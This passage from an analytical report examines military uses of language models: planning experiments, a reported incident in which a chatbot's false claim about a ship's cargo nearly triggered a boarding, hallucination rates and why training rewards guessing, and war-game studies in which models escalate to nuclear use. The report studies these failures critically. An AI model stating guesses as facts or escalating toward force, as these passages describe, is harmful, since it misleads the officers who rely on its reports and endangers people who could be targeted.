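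It is also unclear how far these results apply to language models. Raft, one of the participating companies, announced that it had demonstrated a platform that included large language models and a separate "decision engine", according to *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force* in Defense and Munitions. Ohlund mentioned language models as a possible source of hallucinations in DASH-3, though his team observed none. The Air Force kept the companies anonymous in its results, so outsiders cannot connect a score to a type of software. Matching weapons to targets, as Maven does, does not require a language model. The experiments are good evidence that software can speed up planning, but much weaker evidence for using a language model to do it.

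Later experiments have combined several tools. In May 2026, software from different companies identified objects, matched weapons to them and proposed plans in a single sequence. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team could finish five or six tasks in the time one used to take, 50 minutes to an hour, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. That is one officer's experience, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. Combining tools also makes a mistake somewhere in the sequence more likely. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports faster decisions in another experiment that summer but gives no timings or error rates.

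### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Supporters of Maven often cite the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. Its soldiers used Maven to practise the targeting cycle in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many officers consider the Iraq cell the most efficient in US military history.

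A hundredfold cut in staff is remarkable even if the true figure is somewhat lower. But Probasco's study, which relied on interviews and a visit to one exercise, was about how the Army developed Maven, and it does not explain how anyone measured the two cells' performance. Unlike soldiers in an exercise, the staff in 2003 also faced an enemy who was trying to hide from them and kill them.

The exercises are not evidence for using language models. The software Probasco describes used computer vision to identify possible targets and digital forms to send requests from the analyst to the commander and then to the guns. She published three months before Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership. Most of the saving seems to have come from combining the sensors and paperwork in one system.

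Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If all 20 members of the cell did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS claims that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes on the first day of the Iran war as before, which suggests that this ambition now extends beyond exercises to combat.

Faster planning saves less time than the headline figures suggest if people still check the plans. Suppose that staff need 19 minutes to write a plan and software needs one. If an officer takes 10 minutes to check the software's plan properly, the total falls to 11 minutes. Commanders can save more time only by shortening the check. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, says that heavy reliance on AI in decisions can lead to unintended fighting and leave less room for diplomacy.

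The speed argument would be much stronger if the Air Force published how many bad plans its crews caught and how long they took to catch them. It may already have some of this data, since its researchers recorded the crews' performance and workload in DASH-2. Showing that faster planning wins battles would also require trials against an opponent who adapts, and none of the published DASH results measure performance against one.

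### Falling behind China

Hegseth's AI strategy treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his instruction to manage adoption rates as "decisive variables". According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael believes the department has used too little AI in the past. Michael also worries about relying on a single supplier whose model might fall behind. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets the strategy as a bet on diffusion, meaning that the side that spreads AI through its forces fastest will win.

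RAND (2026) finds that China's armed forces regard AI as central to "intelligentization", one of Xi Jinping's top priorities, and to their goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. The Belfer Center says researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. This is evidence of ambition and experiments, but it does not show that Chinese commanders have gained an advantage from language models.

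A rival's progress also matters much more for some uses than for others. Saving a clerk three hours on a travel form is worthwhile whatever China does, but a warning or a plan loses value if the enemy acts first. The competition argument is therefore quite strong for two degrees of access, intelligence and planning.

The argument from competition is weaker than it looks when applied to weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link may need to find a target by itself, and an army whose drones cannot do this may well lose to one whose drones can. But the drones in Operation Spiderweb used computer vision for this, so a country could keep up without putting a language model in charge of a weapon.

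The argument is strongest in cyber operations, where the model can do the work itself by writing code. Caballero and Jenkins note accusations that state-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia have experimented with language models, and that North Korea's Kimsuky group has used them to write deceptive emails. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends cyber resilience as one of four areas for US military AI, alongside mass, deception and mission command, in which junior leaders act on a commander's intent without waiting for detailed orders.

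A rival's use of such tools can sometimes make even an unreliable one worth having. In the earlier example, suppose the possible missile launcher in the valley will drive away in 12 minutes. Staff who need 19 minutes to plan will always be too late. Software that plans in one minute, followed by a nine-minute check, gives them a chance, even if only 70 percent of its plans work. The tool is worth using if a bad plan only wastes a flight, and more so if the enemy is getting faster. But if a bad plan kills the driver of a timber lorry, the enemy's speed does not reduce that harm. An enemy who learns the tool's habits can also park timber lorries where the tool tends to predict launchers.

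Hegseth's approach makes this distinction harder to apply. He told staff that the department would treat obstacles in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Yet the department needs testing to find out whether a tool fails 3 percent of the time or 30 percent. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption and neglecting reliability. This criticism is fair, because the number of people who use a model cannot show whether it would help them against China. Testing that would require exercises in which equally matched forces fight with and without the model, at each degree of access, and the Pentagon has not published any.

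### Tired people as the standard

In a large bureaucracy, each office shortens and rewrites what the last one sent, which introduces errors. Caballero and Jenkins want researchers to measure how often this happens and compare it with the rate at which models hallucinate. This is more realistic than comparing a model with an ideal officer who reads everything and never gets confused, as critics often do. If a report would otherwise pass through six tired people late at night, a model with a known error rate might well be an improvement.

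This is a good argument, and DASH offers some support for it. The crews forgot or misremembered parts of a briefing package of about 20 pages, while the best software retained all of it. More than half of the human plans in DASH-3 failed the organisers' standard. Critics who demand perfection from software should explain why they accept such failures from staff.

But matching the human error rate is not enough if the software produces far more options. In DASH-2, it generated about 30 times as many options as people did, with a similar error rate, and so about 30 times as many bad ones. How well people filter these determines whether any leads to a bad attack. The many officers in a headquarters also make different mistakes and can correct one another, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once.

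The relevant comparison is between staff with a model and the same staff without it, including the errors people make when they trust the model too much. The DASH tests came close to this comparison, but the published results lack the detail to settle it. An armed force could establish the bureaucratic baseline that Caballero and Jenkins asked for fairly easily, by planting known facts in reports at the bottom of the chain and checking which of them reached the commander intact.

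### Sparing civilians

According to a Belfer Center paper, it is plausible that AI will reduce the number of misidentified targets and unintended civilian deaths. The paper describes systems that monitor patterns of movement, detect civilians passing through an area and recognise the symbols on humanitarian sites, and that can pause an attack when they find a warning sign.

Most of that is work for sensors and image recognition. A language model could contribute by reading written reports. For example, an aid agency might report that 40 families have moved into a disused depot, and two days later the depot might appear on a list of targets. A model that searched every report could connect the two, whereas a busy analyst might never open the agency's message. This could save lives without giving the model any part in choosing targets.

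Using models this way could also go wrong if they are biased. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in models' military decisions, argues that understanding these models' biases is necessary to judge which military uses suit them. A model that gave less weight to reports from one region would give people there less protection, and readers would see no sign of the bias in its fluent summaries.

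Safer strikes can still lead to more deaths overall. If better information halved the number of civilians killed per strike, but faster planning allowed ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians would die. Supporters could reply that a faster campaign may end the war sooner, which is possible but hard to demonstrate. The outcome depends largely on whether commanders use the time they save for more checks or more attacks, and the Army's hope for 1,000 decisions an hour suggests more attacks.

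To test the claim, researchers would need records of civilian harm from comparable strikes planned with and without a language model, and the total number of strikes. Armed forces hold much of this information, but the Pentagon has not released such a comparison for the Iran war. For now, civilian protection is a reason to build and test particular warning tools, but a poor reason for access in general.

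### Models that advise and never decide

Many people who accept some or all of these arguments still want models only to support decisions, never to make them. Jensen and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that models were not reliable enough to act on their own and should "augment rather than replace decision-making". Caballero and Jenkins also favoured supporting roles. Johansson and Riihonen cite earlier work that describes language models as valuable for military decision support, but only as aids to human operators. Colonel Jonathan Zall, one of the officers behind DASH, said that the AI frees people for decisions "that require moral judgement". Claude expects that a person will always have to decide, at some point, that an attack is right.

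The researchers' judgments of what models can do are more than two years old, and models have improved greatly since. This weakens the objection that models reason poorly. It does less to weaken the objection about responsibility, because software cannot be held responsible for an attack the way an officer can.

Some critics think even this limit allows too much. Caballero and Jenkins cite researchers who oppose any use of language models to recommend actions to commanders, and others who fear that reliance on AI would lower the standard of strategic thinking. Military practice is moving the other way. In the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Colonel Teina Stallings-Lilly, who works on the Air Force's programme for the Space Force, describes the department as moving beyond simple decision support.

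The rule also doesn't help an officer who has 80 proposed targets and 45 seconds for each. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, but such plans are a good starting point only if the officer has time to find and fix the other 20 percent.

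## How a model's false statement becomes a military operation

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false statement from a chatbot brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to an intelligence report circulating in the US military, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme through the Middle East. The case is useful because the sources described most of the steps from the chatbot's answer to military aircraft taking off.

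### From the manifest to the boarding teams

The episode began when a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about some intelligence that US Special Operations Command Pacific had on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot's answer combined publicly available information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components.

Accounts differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst gathered the sources. Hindustan Times describes the chatbot drawing on secret government material, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it the sources. If Hindustan Times is right, the chatbot selected the evidence, and the analyst may never have read some of it. That would also suggest the tool was on a government network, because a public chatbot cannot search secret databases. CNN could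 not establish whether the tool was commercial or the government's own. The distinction may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes the result as the kind of document that military decision-makers habitually treat as reliable. The new format added no evidence, but it gave officers far less reason to question the finding. They would probably have questioned it if they had seen it in a screenshot of a chat.

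Four people told CNN that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two people said aircraft were already in the air, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that the chatbot had contributed to it and was wrong about the cargo, and called the operation off. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with the discovery. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

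CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the ship's destination is not public either. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew about the error. Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon responded to CNN. The account of the incident therefore rests on four anonymous sources, and the many later articles repeat CNN's reporting without confirming it.

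Some of them also exaggerate it. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says US forces nearly attacked the ship, whereas CNN's sources described a plan to intercept and board it. One source did say the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted.

It is hard to tell how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of AI-assisted reports or the number that turned out to be false. One source told CNN that hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since these tools spread. In Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's article, longer-serving officials describe pressure on analysts to write and send reports faster, and several sources say that young analysts are more inclined to trust the tools. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error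 Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds that the military has no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for an investigation by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. In their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they want standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No human analyst meets that standard, and a rule about who must check what before a report leaves the office would be easier to enforce.

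The senators also cited press reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data for a strike in Minab, Iran. The strike hit a school and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, investigators found two central failures: staff missed an intelligence analyst's note, and systems did not exchange information. Neither failure was a hallucination, and a model that never invented anything would still have repeated the old data. A low hallucination rate therefore protects against only some false statements.

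### Why models state falsehoods

The real cargo is unknown, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose a manifest lists "centrifuge parts". Dairies spin milk in centrifuges, hospitals spin blood, and enrichment plants spin uranium gas. Suppose also that someone in an intercepted call describes the shipment as sensitive, and the analyst asks the chatbot whether the parts could have a military use.

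Much of the writing about centrifuges and the Middle East concerns Iran's nuclear programme, and little of it covers shipments of dairy equipment. A model trained to predict such text may therefore rate "uranium enrichment" as a likely continuation of its answer, even if nearly all centrifuges shipped to the region go to dairies. The analyst's question makes that continuation even more likely.

Later training can make the problem worse. People comparing two answers tend to find a specific one more helpful than "the documents do not show what these parts are for", and a rater who does not know the facts cannot mark the specific answer down for being wrong. Many tests also give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly, a guess scores 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores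 zero. A developer who trains or selects models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

Developers can change the scoring. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is more than 50 percent. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the average is above zero only when *p* is more than 90 percent. The second rule is much closer to what an armed force should want from a model whose answer could send a boarding party to a ship. It would also make the model less useful for drafting and brainstorming, where a bad suggestion does little harm. That may be one reason commercial models guess as much as they do.

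A guess and a known fact also look the same in a written report. A model might qualify its guess by writing that the parts are "possibly consistent with enrichment". If the analyst then asks for a standard report, the cargo line may become "components for uranium enrichment", because such lines are normally worded that way, and the doubt is lost without anyone deciding to remove it. Something like this may have happened with the Chinese ship, although CNN's sources did not describe the wording of either text.

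All of this can happen without an enemy's involvement. Someone who knew which shipping records the chatbot used could also plant false ones among them, but that is a separate problem with different remedies.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm published the rates below in two articles from autumn 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The last two columns apply each rate to a hypothetical model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly.

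| Model | Hallucination rate | False answers, as a share of all questions | False answers, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), maximum effort | 59% | 23.6% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), maximum effort | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), high effort | 11% | 4.4% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 1.6% | 3% |

In the first row, the imaginary model fails to answer 40 percent of questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of those, so it answers 23.6 percent of all questions falsely (0.59 × 40). At the lowest guessing rate, 4 percent, the figure is 1.6 percent (0.04 × 40). The last column matters more to an officer, who sees the answers but not which of them are guesses. More than a quarter of those answers would be false in the first row, and about one in 38 at the lowest rate.

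A rate of 59 percent means that a model gives false answers to 59 percent of the questions it fails to answer correctly, not to 59 percent of all questions. A low rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score zero. A more accurate model can also give fewer false answers despite having a higher rate. A model that is right 90 percent of the time, with a rate of 59 percent, gives false answers to 5.9 percent of all questions, while one that is right 40 percent of the time, with a rate of 11 percent, gives false answers to 6.6 percent.

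Newer and more capable models do not always guess less. Gemini 4 Carbon succeeds Gemini 4 Argon and beats it on the firm's overall index, but has a higher rate. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models and has the highest rate of the four. The rate seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains a model, so a buyer can do something about it. At equal accuracy, the model with the highest rate would give almost fifteen times as many false answers as the model with the lowest, though the versions on the Pentagon's classified networks may differ from those the firm tested.

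A model's answers to factual questions are still a limited guide to the ship case, because the analyst needed the chatbot to interpret a manifest and some intercepts rather than recall a fact. A model that seldom guesses about facts may still draw a wrong conclusion from documents it is given.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came closer to this kind of work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. A defence ministry that chose between them by benchmark scores would have missed this difference.

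Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, which may be the task most like an intelligence analyst's. In research tasks, however, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes having a chatbot review its own report a less reliable way to catch errors. Epoch's standard is demanding, though, and work can miss it by being shallow or badly organised without containing anything false. The test is therefore better evidence that models still need supervision in analysis than of how often their output is misleading.

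### One ship in 200

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 ship in 200 carries contraband, and a tool detects 95 percent of those ships but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Many people would call this tool 95 percent accurate.

Out of 20,000 ships, 100 carry contraband, and the tool flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the other 19,900, which is 995 ships. If the navy boarded all 1,090 flagged ships, it would find contraband on only 95, about 9 percent.

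Parts for nuclear weapons are much rarer than ordinary contraband. If 1 ship in 10,000 carried them, only about 1 in 500 of the ships flagged by the same tool would have them. Nobody has published such error rates for the analyst's chatbot, so these figures do not show how likely its answer was to be true, but they illustrate why an alarming answer about a rare event needs more evidence than a routine answer about a common one.

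A flagged ship is more likely to carry contraband if there was good reason to suspect it before anyone consulted the tool. If informants' reports have already narrowed the search to a group in which 1 ship in 4 carries contraband, about 86 percent of the flagged ships will carry it. The analyst may have had good reason for suspicion, since the command in Hawaii had collected intelligence about this manifest.

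The other is a second check that does not share the first one's mistakes. If another tool of the same quality, using unrelated evidence, examined the 1,090 flagged ships, it would flag about 90 of the 95 guilty ones and 50 of the innocent ones. The share of correct alarms would rise from 9 percent to about 64 percent. A second check that starts from the first tool's conclusion adds nothing. The analyst's second use of AI was this kind of check, and it gave commanders a new document with the same mistake. If other offices had then repeated the claim in their own reports, a reader could have mistaken those reports for independent confirmation.

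A tool with a high rate of false alarms can still be useful. Searching 1,090 ships' records is much less work than searching 20,000, and missing a real shipment of nuclear parts could be disastrous. Staff can use the list to decide which ships to investigate further, by finding another source on the cargo, getting a photograph of the deck or calling the port. The list becomes dangerous when they treat it as a reason to send aircraft.

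### Twenty steps at 99 percent

Agents add another difficulty because they carry out many steps before anybody sees a result. An agent asked about a ship might find its registration number, translate the manifest, look up each cargo code, trace the owner, and match the date of an intercepted call to the ship's position. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, so nearly one report in five would contain a mistake. With 100 steps, the chance of no mistakes falls to about 37 percent.

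This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors often come in groups. A badly scanned manifest may cause mistakes in the translation, the cargo codes and the owner's name, while a clear one causes none. More than 82 percent of the reports would then be free of errors, but the rest would each contain several mistakes, which might well be consistent with one another. If an agent misreads the name of a dairy company as that of an arms dealer, everything it then finds out about the arms dealer will make the cargo look more suspicious.

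Small gains in reliability have large effects over a long task. A model that is 99.9 percent reliable at each step completes all 20 steps correctly about 98 percent of the time. A model that is 99 percent reliable would do equally well if software or a person caught and corrected nine out of ten of its errors as they occurred. Agents can already notice some mistakes themselves, such as a search that returns nothing, but a search that returns the wrong ship with a very similar name is much harder for them to notice.

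Some mistakes, such as misspelling the captain's name, will not lead anyone to launch aircraft. A military user would want to know which steps can change the conclusion, and put the checks there. For the Chinese ship, identifying the cargo mattered far more than any other step.

### Khlaaf's case against generative AI in targeting

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks that such errors rule out generative AI (software that produces text, images or code, including language models) for targeting altogether. In Khlaaf's view, the technology is too inaccurate whoever supervises it, so the debate about which "red lines" Anthropic or OpenAI should insist on misses the point. The models fabricate information and are unlikely to solve tasks unlike those in their training data, and war constantly produces such tasks. Hallucination is inherent in the models because they work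 with probabilities, and their own suppliers expect it to persist.

Khlaaf also rejects the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons. Often the only difference is a person who may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Khlaaf argues that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable to advise on targets.

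Khlaaf's one figure is weak. Khlaaf writes that the models often produce false output "at a rate of 50% accuracy", but gives no source, model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 does have a hallucination rate of 50 percent, but that is the share of missed questions on which it guessed, not its accuracy. For the imaginary model that knows 60 percent of the answers, about 72 percent of the answers it gives would be correct at the highest hallucination rate in the table, and about 97 percent at the lowest. Epoch's averages of 65 and 82 percent are not accuracy rates either, because they measure quality against an employee's work. Some older model may well have scored 50 percent on some test, but the figure describes current models poorly in general.

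The claim about unfamiliar tasks is also outdated. In 2026, models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and the solutions could not have been in their training data. But a computer can check a proof line by line, which it cannot do for claims made in war. Checking the chatbot's answer about the ship required somebody to find out what was on board.

None of this shows that the models are accurate enough for targeting, which the tests above did not measure. Even if a model proposed targets with the lowest share of false answers in the table, just under 3 percent, about 26 of the first 1,000 targets in the Iran war would have been wrong. Some of these errors might be harmless, such as a second strike on an empty bunker, but one might be a strike on a school.

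Khlaaf's comparison of language models with other safety-critical systems is more convincing. Before engineers put software into an aircraft's flight controls, they have to show how often it fails under the conditions it will meet. A language model's score on factual questions, asked in peacetime by a company that is not trying to deceive it, shows very little about how often it would fail in war. Every sensor makes mistakes, so an error rate above zero does not by itself disqualify a model. But engineers can usually measure how a radar's errors grow with distance or rain, while nobody has an equally good way to predict when a language model will misread a manifest.

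Khlaaf's argument is less convincing when it moves from autonomous weapons to decision support. A model that is wrong 3 percent of the time may be intolerable if its output launches a missile but useful if an analyst has an hour to check it. Khlaaf's conclusion follows only if people rarely catch the errors in practice, which depends on the people as much as on the models. The Chinese ship incident gives some support to both sides, since officers planned a boarding based on a false report and other officials then stopped it.

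Those who want to keep the tools reply that newer models invent less and that staff can check the sources. The Maritime Executive makes the first point without citing evidence, and Artificial Analysis's figures support it only for some models. The second point is better, because an office could require staff to cite the document and passage behind every claim in a report, and have a second person read that passage before the report goes out. Retrieval makes this easier because it produces a list of the documents the model was given.

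Checking 30 claims at two minutes each would take an hour, so staff could limit the full procedure to claims that might lead to the use of force. They would also have to check whether each cited passage supports the claim, because a model may cite a real passage that does not. A model may also combine two true passages into a false conclusion that neither contains, and then each citation will look correct on its own. A chatbot that mixed open shipping records with secret intercepts could easily make this second error, and a colleague without clearance for the intercepts could not check the conclusion.

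A report could at least mark such conclusions as inferences and show which of them came from a model. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes one of CNN's sources on the danger: "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". By CNN's account, officials stopped the boarding by looking more closely at the report, and somebody could have done that before it went out.

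## What language models choose in simulated wars and nuclear crises

A model that gets every fact right can still recommend a bad course of action. There is no agreed right answer to whether a country should threaten, attack or wait, so researchers put models into simulated crises and record what they choose. The results have led to alarming headlines about models choosing to use nuclear weapons. Most of these experiments have the model play a national leader, a role nobody proposes to give it in practice, and the rules of the simulation strongly affect its choices.

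### Eight nations, fourteen days

Most later work builds on an experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and four colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). A single model played all eight nations of an invented world, each with its own history and goals. On each of 14 simulated days, the model received a description of the world and chose actions for each nation from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. A language model then described the consequences, and the next day started from that description.

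To compare games, Rivera's team gave each action a value. Elbaum and Panter (2025), who later rebuilt the experiment, report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the values ranged from −2 for a step such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear attack. On this scale, 30 peace initiatives cancel out one nuclear strike. Because models answer partly at random, Rivera's team ran each game ten times. The games started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

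The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base (an unfinished version of GPT-4), Claude 2 and Llama 2. All of them escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *AI in War* (Everill, 2024) notes that no model de-escalated substantially and that GPT-3.5's escalation scores rose most steeply. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). GPT-4-Base was the most prone to severe actions. It was also the only model that had not been trained further using people's ratings of its answers, so that training probably produces some restraint.

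One weakness of the design is that a language model also decided what happened each day. If it described a routine naval exercise as a provocation, the other nations could retaliate even though no player had meant to escalate. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, calls this "escalation-through-adjudication" and lists it among five ways such games can fail.

Rivera's experiment also had no human players. Max Lamparth, a co-author, worked with another team in 2024 to compare models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and did not adjust meaningfully to different kinds of opponent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says more cautiously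 that models "can be" more aggressive. Both report that changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. This comparison is valuable because the more recent experiments have no human group, but its models are now at least two years old.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two opposing nuclear-armed states in a simulation. One state has the better nuclear arsenal and the other has the larger army. On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move and announces what it intends to do. It then chooses an action, which may differ from the announcement. Both sides act at the same time.

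The 30 possible actions run from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each has a value from −95 to 1,000, but the models receive only the descriptions. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaces a model's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. A side wins by taking enough territory or by being ahead when time runs out.

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Payne counted every action with a value of 450 or more as nuclear use, and two of those actions are threats against the enemy's homeland, not attacks. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action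 that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

Nuclear threats rarely worked. The opponent reduced its own level of force after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those at or above the line for tactical use. (Payne's popular summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25 percent for tactical use, but in the paper that figure also covers milder steps such as nuclear alerts.) Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, in 6.9 percent of moves. King's College London presented this as a challenge to the assumption that AI systems will default to cooperative or "safe" outcomes.

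The rules explain much of this. After each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' values. If one side launches a full-scale conventional assault, worth 80, and the other proposes a ceasefire, worth −15, the gap is 95 and the side that proposed the ceasefire loses territory. If it had also launched an assault, it would have lost troops but no territory. A side that makes a concession therefore always loses territory unless its opponent concedes at least as much, and a side that loses enough territory loses the game.

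Another rule rewards crossing the nuclear threshold, because a threat to destroy the enemy's cities counts only as a much milder threat until one side has used a nuclear weapon. The models saw territory change hands but not the numbers.

The written scenarios also discourage concessions. In one, allies will defect if the leader backs down. Another, about an expected enemy first strike, includes the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Claude reasoned in one game, "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now." A human player given the same instructions might also have conceded little.

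GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the threshold for nuclear use in one of six games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight games and won six. Payne concludes that a model's trained restraint can fail under pressure, so a model that looks safe in one test may be dangerous in another.

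That is plausible, but the games with deadlines also had more desperate scenarios, including the imminent nuclear strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a much calmer result when they let models set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. They avoided war, and did so again after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. They began to use nuclear weapons when Red was then explicitly instructed to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

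League and Dawson suggest that the goals of the game cause escalation more than the models' dispositions do. They don't claim to have shown this, because they ran each version only a few times and their study differed from Payne's in at least two respects. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead attribute escalation to the training text, which contains a great deal of deterrence theory and much less about how leaders de-escalate. Both explanations could be right, since an instruction to win may lead a model to draw on what its training text contains about winning.

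*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited. Most ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid severe damage. Every contest in Payne's tournament had a decisive winner, and a game that must produce one gives little evidence about whether models would compromise.

### The same question, asked five times

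Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions instead of having them play a game. They work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that also supplies language-model tools to the US military. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. About half concern how far a state should escalate in a crisis. The others cover arms control, whether a state should build nuclear weapons, and how it should respond to another state's nuclear programme. Software turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by swapping in different countries and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

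In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the combined rate for nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models.

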